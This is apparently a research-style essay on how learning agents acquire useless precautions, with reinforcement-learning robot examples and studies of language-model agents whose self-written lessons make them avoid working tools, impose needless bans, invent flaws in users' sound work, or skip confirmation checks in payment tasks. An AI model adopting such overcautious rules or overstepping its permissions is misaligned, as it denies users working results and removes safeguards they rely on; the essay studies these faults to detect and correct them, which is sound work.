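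Precautions can also help people face what they fear. Protective gear, for example, has helped people get closer to a spider. And removing precautions doesn't always help. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that a workbook for reducing safety behaviours didn't work in a study of college students. The researcher warned that cutting back without a clinical need might even be harmful.

The same trade-off applies to the robot. If it will enter the corridor only after sounding its horn, disconnecting the horn may make it go back to the detour, where it learns nothing about the corridor. It may be better to let the robot use the horn at first and then disable the horn on a growing share of trips.

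### Fifty-nine silent trips

Suppose the robot has made 1,000 trips through the corridor, sounded its horn on every one and never slipped. Perhaps it would slip on 5% of trips without the horn, and the horn prevents every slip. Or perhaps the floor is dry and the robot would not slip anyway. Both explanations predict 1,000 trips without a slip, so the log is not evidence for one over the other.

The effect of the horn is

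accident rate without the horn − accident rate with the horn

and the log contains no data for the first term. *Unintended Consequences* makes a more general point about agents that revise their causal beliefs by watching the results of their own actions. According to *Unintended Consequences* (2026), such agents may fail to reach correct beliefs even after infinitely many interactions.

Getting the missing data requires silencing the horn. If the slip rate without it were 5%, the chance of n clear trips in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 trips and 4.8% for 59. So 59 clear silent trips rule out a slip rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Lower rates take more trips to rule out, roughly 3 divided by the rate. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trips.

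A slip on a silent trip doesn't prove that the horn works, because the robot might have slipped even with the horn. The evaluator has to compare two accident rates, which takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the horn cuts slips from 5% of trips to 2%, the evaluator would need about 590 trips with the horn and 590 without.

People often misjudge such cases even when they could collect the data themselves. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014) asked 74 people to play doctors. Each saw 50 imaginary patients and decided whether to give each one a medicine. The medicine did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. One group learned that it caused a permanent rash, and gave it to fewer than half of the patients. The other group heard of no side effects, gave it to more than half and rated it as more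 effective. The difference in belief came entirely from how often people used the medicine, and those who used it most had seen the fewest patients recover without it.

According to the review *Illusions of causality*, these illusions are stronger when the good outcome is common anyway. With safety precautions, it usually is, since most trips end without an accident whatever the robot does. But most of these experiments involve actions meant to produce something good, and Blanco and Matute (2014) note in *Exploring the Factors That Encourage the Illusions of Control* that less is known about actions meant to prevent something bad.

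A simple value learner can also get stuck on a precaution that carries a small penalty. Suppose the robot keeps separate estimates for entering silently and entering with the horn, and both start at 10. It slips on a silent trip, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the silent estimate falls to 0, so it now uses the horn every time. If the floor is dry from then on and each blast loses 0.1 points, the horn estimate settles at 9.9. The robot would need 21 silent trips to raise the silent estimate above that, compared with 11 if each blast lost a whole point. The hot stove effect applies here to leaving out the precaution, and the smaller the penalty, the more silent trips the robot needs to unlearn the precaution.

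### What trained agents have done

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of apparent superstition in a trained agent. An actor-critic agent learned to play a small video game called Invest, in which it could pay 3 points to a green "banker", who disappeared and came back 30 time steps later with 5. In all five training runs, the agent paid the banker, ran to the far right of the map, waited in a corner until the banker returned, then ran back to invest again. It would have earned more by waiting beside the banker's spot.

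Bontrager and colleagues suspect that an agent once happened to be in that spot when a payout arrived, and they liken this to Skinner's account of his pigeons. But they noticed that the walk took about as long as the payout, so the agent may have been using the walk as a clock. The runs fit a mixture of the two explanations. Every agent went to the far side, which suggests a shared cause, but some chose the top corner and others the bottom one.

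The habit concerned a reward rather than harm. The same agents also learned to avoid investing, because each investment brought an immediate loss and the payout came later. This avoidance wasn't a useless precaution, since it made them give up a profitable option. Early in training, they invested by accident with all three bankers and scored fairly well. They then stopped using the blue banker, the red one and finally the green one, and later returned only to the green one.

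A report from game developers comes closer to showing harm. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained teams of agents for a skating game. An agent could lose points because of something an opponent did far away, so it could easily learn to associate the loss with its own latest move. When the developers used penalties, training eventually produced agents that did nothing. They credit *action masking*, which removes currently impossible actions from the agent's options, with fixing this. They also trained on larger batches of experience so that coincidences would matter less. But they didn't measure whether the idle agents had wrongly linked their moves to the penalties, and unstable training could have had other causes.

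There is some evidence of superstitious reward-seeking in trained agents, but almost no direct evidence of superstitious avoidance. None of these experiments shows an agent that learned a useless precaution after an accident and kept it up. Nakayashiki's language-model agents drew false lessons from chance failures, but they switched tools instead of adding a precaution. The horn arithmetic suggests the fault is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

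### Habits that work only on the usual path

Researchers have more carefully studied a related fault called *policy confounding*, in which an agent's own narrow routine creates a false link between what the agent observes and what it gains. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrated it in a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze.

At the start, the agent sees a green or a purple signal. It then walks right and chooses between a green and a purple goal. The goal that matches the signal earns +1, the other earns −1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The agent always sees its position but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour. Once it has found the shortest routes, though, it can settle into taking an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. From then on, it can infer the right goal from its position and forget the signal.

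Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed an agent on the upper path down and an agent on the lower path up. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the right goal. During training, their scores on the icy maze rose, then fell as they committed to a routine, while their scores on the ordinary maze stayed high.

The formal definition compares watching the agent with intervening. Let Φ(s) be the part of its situation s that the agent takes into account, here its position. A policy confounds Φ if, for some situation and some action a,

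R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch occurs in predictions of what comes next. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives there by following its policy. On the right side, "do" means that somebody puts it there, whatever route it would normally have taken. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path always earns +1. If somebody sets it down there, it earns +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

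Safety habits can fail in the same way. Suppose a lamp at the corridor entrance lights up when the pipe is leaking. The robot learns to keep left and drive slowly when the lamp is lit, and to keep right and drive fast when it isn't. After enough trips, it can ignore the lamp once inside and choose its speed by which side it is on, because it is on the left only when the floor is wet. If a parked trolley then forces it to the right on a wet day, it speeds up and slips. Slowing down does prevent slips, but the robot now uses the wrong cue to decide when to do it.

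The remedies that Suau and colleagues tested all give the agent more varied experience. A deep Q-network with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps handled the ice well, because the buffer still held experience from before the routine formed. With a 10,000-step buffer, it failed unless it kept choosing actions at random 10% of the time. PPO coped when random actions replaced 20% of its choices, but in another maze random actions weren't enough.

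That maze, Key2Door, is a corridor where the agent has to fetch a key from one end and open a door at the other. The agent earns +1 only if it reaches the door with the key. During training it always starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it nears the door, and it can learn to head for the door without checking for the key. If it starts beside the door instead, it tries to go through without the key.

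Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, used this maze to study the *advantage function*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of the situation, as the agent represents it

Many learning methods make an action more or less likely in proportion to its value or advantage. The table shows the advantages of moving towards the door from the cell beside it, for an agent that considers only its position.

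| How often the agent picks the best action | Chance that it has the key there | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | +0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | +0.006 | −0.994 |

The plain values would be 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. Training on those values strongly pushes an agent towards the door when it has the key but doesn't push it away when it lacks the key, so the agent has little reason to check which is true. Training on advantages hardly changes the agent in the common case but changes it a lot in the rare one. Suau proves that the size of the advantage includes the factor 1 − P, where P is the probability of that exact situation and action given what the agent takes into account.

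In Suau's experiments, agents trained on advantages did well from the new starting point and agents trained on plain values did badly. But PPO normally uses advantages, and it had failed on the ice. Suau suspects this happened because a common setting, which rescales the advantages within each batch, removes their benefit. Agents with that setting failed in Key2Door, so builders who use PPO should check whether it is on. Larger batches helped in two of the mazes but made little difference in the icy one.

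All of this evidence comes from three simple mazes designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks. The remedy also works by giving extra weight to unusual trips, so it needs some to exist. An agent can learn a lot from one silent trip in a thousand, but the remedy can't help if the agent sounds its horn on every trip.

### Removing one precaution at a time

To test a precaution, the evaluator lists everything the robot does before or during a risky trip, disables one of those actions, and compares accident rates with and without it. The evaluator should toss a coin before each trip to decide whether to disable the action, because if the robot sounded its horn only in wet weather, trips with the horn would have more accidents even if the horn helped. The evaluator should also count every kind of accident, since a horn that doesn't prevent slips may still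 warn people to get out of the way.

Removing precautions one at a time can mislead when two of them prevent the same harm. The table shows invented results for a robot that sounds its horn, drives slowly and keeps to the dry edge of a leaky corridor.

| What the evaluator removes | Slips per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Horn | 11 |
| Low speed | 12 |
| Keeping to the edge | 9 |
| Low speed and keeping to the edge | 80 |
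| All three | 82 |

Driving slowly and keeping to the edge each protect the robot when the other is removed, although every precaution looks unnecessary when it alone is removed. The horn makes no visible difference even when the robot strays from the edge or drives fast, but with 1,000 trips per row, the evaluator could miss an effect of just under one slip per 100 trips.

The robot may also make up for a missing precaution. If it drives more slowly whenever its horn is broken, a low accident rate doesn't show that the horn was useless. The evaluator should record the robot's speed and route on every trip, and hold them fixed if necessary.

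To test for policy confounding, the evaluator leaves the precautions unchanged and forces the robot off its usual path, for example by blocking its normal lane with a trolley or starting it halfway down the corridor. The hazard has to stay the same, so that any extra accidents come from the change of path. The ice that Suau and colleagues used met a similar condition, because it sent agents along routes that were already possible in the original maze. If a robot trained in both lanes slips on 1% of trips in each, but the tested robot slips on 1% in its usual lane and 10% in the other, the tested robot's caution depends on its routine.

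These tests only show what a precaution does. To test whether the robot can learn that a precaution does nothing, the evaluator leaves learning switched on during the silent trips and then reconnects the horn. The value learner described earlier should stop using the horn after 21 clear silent trips. If a robot with the same learning rule still sounds its horn after 59 such trips, something other than missing evidence is keeping the habit going.

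### When a useless precaution is worth keeping

It can be reasonable to take a precaution that turns out to be useless. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) summarises the usual argument that looking for patterns helps people predict danger, and that acting on a pattern makes sense if the harm this might prevent when the pattern is true is much greater than the harm it does when the pattern is false.

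For the robot, a slip is 50 points worse than a clear trip. If the horn prevented slips on 5% of trips, it would save an average of 2.5 points a trip. Each blast loses 0.1 points, so the robot should sound the horn whenever the chance that it works is above 0.1/2.5, or 4%. A robot that is 95% sure the horn is useless should still sound it on the next trip.

With 10,000 trips ahead, though, the robot should test whether the horn works. If there is a 5% chance that it does, 59 silent trips lose about 7 points on average from extra slips and save about 6 points in horn blasts. If the horn turns out to be useless, dropping it saves nearly 1,000 points over the remaining trips. But if a slip would destroy the robot and lose 60,000 points, the same test would lose about 2,850 points on average, more than sounding a useless horn could ever waste. That robot should keep sounding its horn unless somebody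 can test the horn in a simulator.

Compte doesn't think false beliefs survive only because holding them does little harm, since people often keep them despite plenty of evidence. In Compte's model, people ignore weak evidence and count each strong piece the same. One busy night on a maternity ward at full moon seems like strong evidence that the moon matters, while each ordinary night seems like very weak evidence. People therefore ignore the ordinary nights, and the belief grows whether or not it is true. A robot that learned only from striking events could make the same mistake by remembering the one slip when its horn was broken and discarding the trips when nothing happened. Compte suggests that people would be less biased if they judged evidence in large batches, as an evaluator does by looking at all 59 silent trips together.

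A precaution that carries only a small penalty can also do harm if the agent relies on it instead of on something that works. Blanco and colleagues point out that some patients use homeopathy in place of effective treatment, sometimes with fatal results. Similarly, a robot that attributes its safety to its horn might drive into a corridor it would otherwise avoid. An evaluator can test for this by offering the robot a visibly wet corridor, sometimes with the horn connected and sometimes without. If the robot enters more often when it can sound the horn, the horn is doing far more harm than the penalty of 0.1 points a trip.

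## Checking agents that write lessons from their own failures

A language-model agent can learn to avoid something by writing a lesson about it in its memory. Its caution should be easier to inspect than a neural network's, because an evaluator can read the lesson. But the wording of a lesson is a poor predictor of how the agent will act, so the evaluator also has to compare the agent's choices with and without it.

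### From a failed run to a written rule

The agent attempts a task, and a program or a person marks it as a success or a failure. A language model, often the same one, reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson. The agent reads that lesson before attempting a later task, and that attempt produces a new record and perhaps a new lesson.

In Reflexion, an early example introduced by Noah Shinn and co-workers in 2023, the model writes reflections on a failed attempt and reads them before trying again. ReasoningBank, a 2025 method by Siru Ouyang and co-workers, also learns from successes, and gives the model a different instruction for each outcome. After a failure, the model has to work out why the attempt failed and write up to three lessons for avoiding such failures. This instruction assumes that the agent did something wrong, which isn't always true.

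Even when the agent did make mistakes, the writer may not be able to tell which mistake mattered. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the only label is success or failure for the whole attempt, so the writer has to guess which of many actions caused the outcome.

Suppose an agent exports sales records every night. Tool A has worked in 216 of its last 240 runs, or 90%, and tool B in 144 of 240, or 60%. Tonight A fails, which lowers its success rate to 89.6%. A would have to fail 120 times in a row, including tonight, for its rate to fall to B's. But a lesson such as "Switch to the other tool after an error" doesn't include these counts, so an agent that follows it may abandon A after a single failure.

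Switching can still be right if the failure means that A has broken. Let q be the chance, before tonight's run, that A had broken and would now fail every time. After the failure, that chance rises to

q / (q + 0.1 × (1 − q))

because a working A fails only 10% of the time. B becomes the better choice when this exceeds one third, since A's chance of success is then below 0.9 × 2/3 = 60%. That happens when q is above about 4.8%. So an agent that thought there was a 10% chance of a lasting fault would be right to switch, while one that knew failures were independent would not.

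### A better tool that fails by chance

Nakayashiki measured how often a lesson from a chance failure changes a model's next choice. Each of 256 invented scenarios had a routine task and two tools that cost the same. A log gave the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had worked in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%, so one more failure would not have changed which tool was better.

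A model read a scripted record of the previous run and wrote a lesson, following slightly modified instructions from ReasoningBank. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the previous run, and one note, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The note was that lesson, a lesson written from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave about 90,000 answers in total.

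After the better tool failed by chance, models that read a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when they read either the irrelevant fact or a lesson written from a success. Models in all these sessions had the same log with the failure in it, so the failure alone hardly affected the choice. The lesson alone hardly affected it either, since models that read the same lesson after a successful run chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. Part of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice. The test can't rule this out because no version used a note that repeated the failure without giving advice.

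Lucky successes had almost no such effect. When the worse tool had happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instruction to find a way to prevent the failure may explain the difference. After a success, by contrast, the log itself is a reason not to use the worse tool. The experiment didn't test this explanation. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

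The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance. The last two columns show the effect of changing the instruction for writing lessons.

| Model | Lesson, original instruction | Irrelevant fact | Lesson, told to judge the decision | Lesson, allowed to say "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
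| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Each model read lessons it had written itself, so these figures don't show whether a model that switched was bad at writing lessons or at using them. A score of zero in about 256 scenarios is also consistent with a true rate of around 1%.

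Searching the lessons for the worse tool's name would not have predicted these results. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of the lessons it wrote after chance failures but never chose that tool. One of those lessons described the failure as "expected variance" and recommended keeping the more reliable tool. Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in such lessons but chose it in 10.5% of runs.

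In one scenario, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. That advice is sensible during a run, but the new session applied it to its first choice in the next run, before anything had failed.

A model can also resist a planted order and still follow its own lessons. In 1,024 answers, Kimi K3 never followed the order to use the worse tool, but it switched to that tool in 12.5% of runs after reading its own lesson from a chance failure.

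Both revisions of the writing instruction helped on average. The first added three sentences telling the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second used the same instruction for successes and failures and invited the writer to say when nothing needed to change. It reduced the average rate to 3.1%, but it combined two changes, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Neither revision helped Mistral Large 4 much.

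The models named a tool but didn't run it, so the experiment covers only one choice after one lesson and can't show how long the avoidance would last. If an agent did stop using the better tool, the hot stove effect could keep it from having the successes that would correct the lesson.

### One failed combination becomes a ban

Agents did carry out their choices over many attempts in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 20 text games with unfamiliar rules that players must discover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times and can carry information from one attempt to the next.

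In a game called Gemforge, players combine ingredients to make gems. One agent used Claude Opus 5 with a method called EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. After a single combination failed, the method added a rule to avoid many others, including an untested one that would have worked. As long as the agent followed the rule, it couldn't discover this. This is one case from the game logs, and the benchmark gives no figure for how often such bans occur.

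Li and colleagues also compared summaries of past attempts with the complete records. The table shows the average score over all attempts and the gain from the first few attempts to the last few.

| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3, average | Kimi K3, gain | Opus 5, average | Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete records | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
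| Reflexion's lessons | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank's lessons | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| EvoTest's rewritten instructions | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Procedures from successful attempts only | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

With Kimi K3, complete records gave the largest gain and tied for the best average. With Opus 5, EvoTest had the best average and ReasoningBank the largest gain, so a builder can't assume complete records are always better. Gaps of less than a point, such as 48.8 against 48.2, probably mean little with three trials per game.

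Li and colleagues attribute the success of complete records with Kimi K3 to the evidence those records preserve. If an agent draws the wrong conclusion from a failed combination, it can go back to the record and see that it tried only one combination, whereas a summary may contain only the resulting ban.

Written lessons were still useful on balance. Both models scored higher with Reflexion or ReasoningBank than with no memory. The method that ignored failed attempts helped much less, though it also stores whole procedures instead of lessons.

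### Notes that lose their conditions

A lesson can be correct and still cause harm if the writer leaves out when it applies. Suppose tool A always fails during a two-hour nightly backup and works normally the rest of the time. The note "Don't use A during the backup" causes no needless avoidance, but the shorter note "Don't use A" is wrong for the other 22 hours. If tasks arrive evenly through the day, an agent that follows the shorter note will avoid A needlessly on about 92% of them.

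*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of conditions as one of two ways that notes overgeneralize. The other is that an agent applies a note too widely even though the note still states its conditions, as Qwen 3.8 Max did with its advice about failed backups.

In the experiment closest to learned avoidance, users told a model how uncritical feedback had hurt them. For example, one user had failed an exam after receiving reassurance instead of corrections. The model could save notes about the conversation. In a new session, it read a note and judged 40 sound arguments. Another model checked whether the first model had claimed flaws that weren't there.

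Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly criticised about 1% of the arguments without notes and 60% with them. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 65%, Claude Fable 5 reached 54% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 46%, all from 4% or less without notes. The notes also made all five models in the experiment give correct mathematical proofs lower grades. When the user's poem was the better of two, Opus 4.7 preferred it 24% of the time with notes, down from 55% without them.

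About 92% of these notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. The users had good reason to want more careful criticism, but a request to point out real errors doesn't justify inventing them. An evaluator should test such notes on both flawed and sound work, because a model that criticises everything would look excellent if all the test arguments were flawed.

Agents can also overgeneralize a permission, just as the feedback notes overgeneralized a warning. In another experiment, users asked agents to stop requesting confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents' notes then led them to skip necessary checks in simulated high-stakes tasks, including payments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 66–81% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, compared with less than 1% without memory.

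A model judge rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than what the user had said. However, these ratings didn't consistently predict how often the agents acted unsafely. Liang and colleagues conclude that reading the notes is not enough to judge their effects.

Complete transcripts of the chores usually did less harm than notes, but they still raised the rate of unsafe actions to 10–60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In tasks where the agent carried out a batch of decisions, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a note or a transcript. A transcript keeps the original conditions, so its effect must come from how the agent reads it. A lesson therefore needs to keep the original conditions, but that may not be enough.

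### Avoidance rules written for one task

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tried an agent that stores records of past attempts but no lessons. Before a new task, it can read similar records directly or have a model turn them into lessons, which it deletes after the task.

One of its options is to write avoidance rules. The model reads up to five failed attempts at similar tasks, plus a successful one for comparison if available, and writes rules of the form "do NOT do X because Y". In a constructed example, an agent fails to heat a tomato because it hasn't picked it up, and the model writes a rule against heating anything the agent isn't holding. The other options are to copy patterns from successful attempts, write a plan based on them, or use the records without a summary.

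Wang and colleagues tested agents that always used the same kind of guidance, using the model Qwen3-Coder-Next. Plans worked best for simulated household tasks and copying successful patterns worked best for online shopping, so avoidance rules were not the best fixed choice on either benchmark. An agent that chose among all four options based on past results did better than any fixed choice, succeeding on 96% of household tasks and 54% of shopping tasks. It wrote avoidance rules for some tasks, which suggests that they have a use, but the program also forced it to try every option occasionally.

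A separate comparison measured what happens when the agent stores its guidance for later tasks instead of discarding it.

| Model and benchmark | Success, guidance discarded | Success, guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

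Discarding worked better in all four cases. But these figures combine every kind of guidance, so they don't show how much of the harm came from stored avoidance rules.

Deleting a bad rule may not remove its influence. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which a bad rule shapes an agent's attempts, and a model then repeats the rule's mistake in a new rule based on those attempts. Avoidance seems especially likely to produce this cycle. If an agent follows the rule "Don't use tool A" for a month, that month's records contain only uses of the alternative, tool B. A model that reads them may recommend B again, even if someone has deleted the rule. In Wang and colleagues' agent records, lessons with a harmful predecessor were usually more likely to look harmful, which fits this cycle. But difficult tasks could make both lessons look harmful, so this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

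In a small test of rule content, the same model attempted 30 app-based tasks and succeeded on 40% with correct rules, 20% with incorrect rules and 23% with no rules. The gap between incorrect rules and no rules is about one task, so the test shows more clearly that good rules help than that bad ones hurt.

### Keeping the evidence beside the lesson

Lee and colleagues keep written lessons but let the agent check them. Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the complete record of the attempt it came from and to a short explanation of why that attempt succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons and is told to open the linked evidence when a lesson lacks necessary detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

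In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a procedure that works, while another lesson recommended it. An agent with access to the evidence opened the record of a successful attempt, corrected the bad lesson and completed the task. An agent that had only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed.

Across eight sets of tasks, Lee and colleagues counted failures on tasks that the agent normally solved without memory. The failure rate was 6.5% with lessons alone and 4.5% with the evidence attached. Memory didn't necessarily cause these failures, because agents also fail familiar tasks by chance, and rerunning the tasks without memory gave a failure rate of 9.7%. The 6.5% and 4.5% rates can still be usefully compared, since both agents had the same lessons. The average score also rose from 87.0 to 90.2, while the cost of running each task rose by 17%.

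The evidence mattered most for lessons from failures. When agents had only lessons from failed attempts, without the evidence, they failed 9.3% of the crafting tasks and 9.4% of the science tasks that were normally solved. Adding the evidence lowered these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%. Yet agents scored better overall with lessons from failed attempts alone than with lessons from successful attempts alone, and best with both. Banning lessons from failures would therefore discard useful information.

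Evidence attached to a lesson can correct it only if that evidence is relevant. For tool A, the record of 216 successes in 240 runs would show that one failure is normal. The crafting agent likewise needed a successful attempt to look at. If an agent tried something once, failed and never tried again, the only evidence attached is that failure. The agent may notice that the lesson claims too much, but it has to try again to find out whether the ban is wrong.

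### Testing a lesson before storing it

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat each lesson as a hypothesis. The writer must state when the lesson applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how a program can check for it. The system then runs the agent on the same test tasks with and without the lesson.

By default, these tasks consist of eight where the lesson should help, 16 counterexamples that look similar but may not call for the lesson, and up to 16 that the agent already solves. The system stores a lesson only if it helps enough on the first group and does little or no harm on the others. If the lesson helps but fails in a recognisable subset of cases, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again.

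In the backup example, the lesson "Don't use tool A" would help during the backup but do harm on tasks at other times, so the system could narrow it to "Don't use A during the backup". The test works because the copy of the agent without the lesson still uses A. This provides the re-exposure that the lesson would otherwise prevent, before the agent starts to rely on the lesson.

Without the counterexamples, the share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on web tasks fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Web success also fell to 37.1% without narrowing, to 36.7% when a language model's judgement replaced the tests, and to 35.6% without the required structure for lessons. In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons and rejected 101 others that were useful on their target tasks but failed on about 23% of the counterexamples.

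Even a lesson that passes all 16 counterexamples could, at 95% confidence, fail on as many as 17% of similar tasks. Chance outcomes can also make a harmless lesson look bad. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with or without the lesson, each comparison has a 9% chance of showing success without the lesson and failure with it. Over 16 comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is 78%. The system therefore has to repeat each task several times, or it may judge a lesson by luck, as the original writer did.

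Tang and colleagues also monitor lessons after storing them and stop using those that cause too many failures. This monitoring is less useful for lessons that teach avoidance, because an agent kept away from a working tool may complete its tasks another way and never register a failure. The method also needs tasks that a program can check and that the agent can safely attempt without the lesson. That rules out, for example, running a command on a customer's database to find out whether it destroys the database.

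### Showing a lesson only when a failure begins

Some lessons help only after something has gone wrong. "If repeated searches find nothing, use broader terms" is good advice for an agent stuck in a search, but it may distract one that has already found the right product. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could see such recovery rules throughout a shopping task. It found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

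The researchers first removed the lessons about failures from a collection of advice built by another method, ACE. The average shopping score rose from 0.335 to 0.391, and completion of recorded web tasks rose from 56% to 64%. The lessons had done more harm when the failure they warned about was absent than good when it occurred.

The paper's system, Sentry, keeps the lessons but hides them from the agent until they are needed. It checks the agent's last five steps for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or claims that don't match what the agent has seen. When it finds a problem, it shows the agent up to five lessons about that kind of failure. It then checks the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

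To isolate the effect of timing, Ji and colleagues gave two agents the same fixed set of lessons. Both agents saw relevant lessons after a failure, but one could also see the whole set all the time.

| Lessons available | Shopping score | Web tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 53.3% |
| Relevant lessons after a failure | 0.364 | 65.1% |
| The same, plus the whole set always in view | 0.296 | 59.9% |

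In a nine-billion-parameter model, keeping the whole set in view removed more than half of the benefit on shopping tasks and almost half on web tasks. A larger model also did better with Sentry than with other systems that intervene during a task, but the timing comparison used only the smaller model.

This repair fits the lessons that misled models in Nakayashiki's experiment. If the advice to switch backup tools appears only after a tool has failed in the current run, the agent can't apply it to its first choice. But a builder shouldn't hide a warning about harm that the agent can't undo, because the agent needs to know before it runs a command that the command deletes the database.

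### Including a real breakdown in the test

A lesson writer that always concluded "no change needed" would score perfectly in a test with only chance failures, but it would also keep using a tool that had stopped working. Nakayashiki tested the two revised instructions only with failures that provided no new information about the tool, so how the instructions affect learning from real breakdowns is unknown.

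An evaluator can add scenarios in which tool A is broken, with an error message or a series of failures that distinguishes the breakdown from bad luck. Suppose a new instruction for writing lessons reduces needless switching after a chance failure from 12% to 3% of cases, but also reduces justified switching after a breakdown from 90% to 70%. A working A has a 90% chance of success on the next run and B has 60%, so the instruction saves 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.027 successes per chance failure. A broken A has no chance of success, so the instruction loses 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 successes per breakdown. For the next run alone, the instruction is worth using only if chance failures are more than about 4.4 times as common as breakdowns.

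The evaluator should then repair A without telling the agent and let it continue through many tasks, writing and reading lessons as usual. The evaluator should log which lessons the agent read before each choice and whether it tried A again. Further successes with B don't show whether A works, and a lesson stays in memory unless the program deletes or revises it.

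## Correcting faulty avoidance without causing new harm

An agent that avoids something harmless usually has to encounter it again to learn that it is harmless. Therapists have worked on the same problem for decades. In *exposure therapy*, a patient repeatedly faces a feared object or situation without the expected harm. This helps many people with anxiety disorders, but their fear often returns. Research on why it returns is also useful for correcting faulty avoidance in robots.

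### Why fear comes back

*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews evidence that exposure does not erase the original lesson. Suppose a rat learns that a tone comes with a shock, then hears the tone many times without a shock until it is calm. The rat now has two memories of the tone, and its surroundings determine which one it acts on. Bouton compares the tone to the word "Fire!", whose meaning depends on whether it is shouted in a cinema or at a shooting range.

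The clearest evidence comes from experiments that move the animal. In one, rats had eight trials with a shock, then 84 without a shock in a different chamber. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of these, but became afraid again when the experimenters returned them to the chamber where the shocks had happened. Psychologists call this *renewal*, and other experiments have found it after more than 160 trials without a shock. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that it also occurs in pigeons and humans.

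Fear can return without a change of place, just because time has passed (*spontaneous recovery*). In Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first test after a delay could be as strong as it was at the end of the original training. A few new shocks without the tone can also revive fear of the tone (*reinstatement*). Bouton's group saw this only when the rats got those shocks in the same chamber as the later test of the tone.

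The effect seems weaker in people than in rats. Students who feared spiders spent one session with a tarantula, either in a room or on a patio. A week later, those who met the spider in the other place regained about 30% of the distress they had lost, compared with 7.5% for those who met it in the same place. Bouton suggests this could be because the students were tested somewhere new, whereas most of the rats were tested where they had learned the fear.

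Bouton also points out that animals quite easily apply the first thing they learn about a signal in new places, but they treat the second as an exception that holds only where they learned it. Fear therefore carries over to new places more readily than its correction does.

### What a robot keeps of the old lesson

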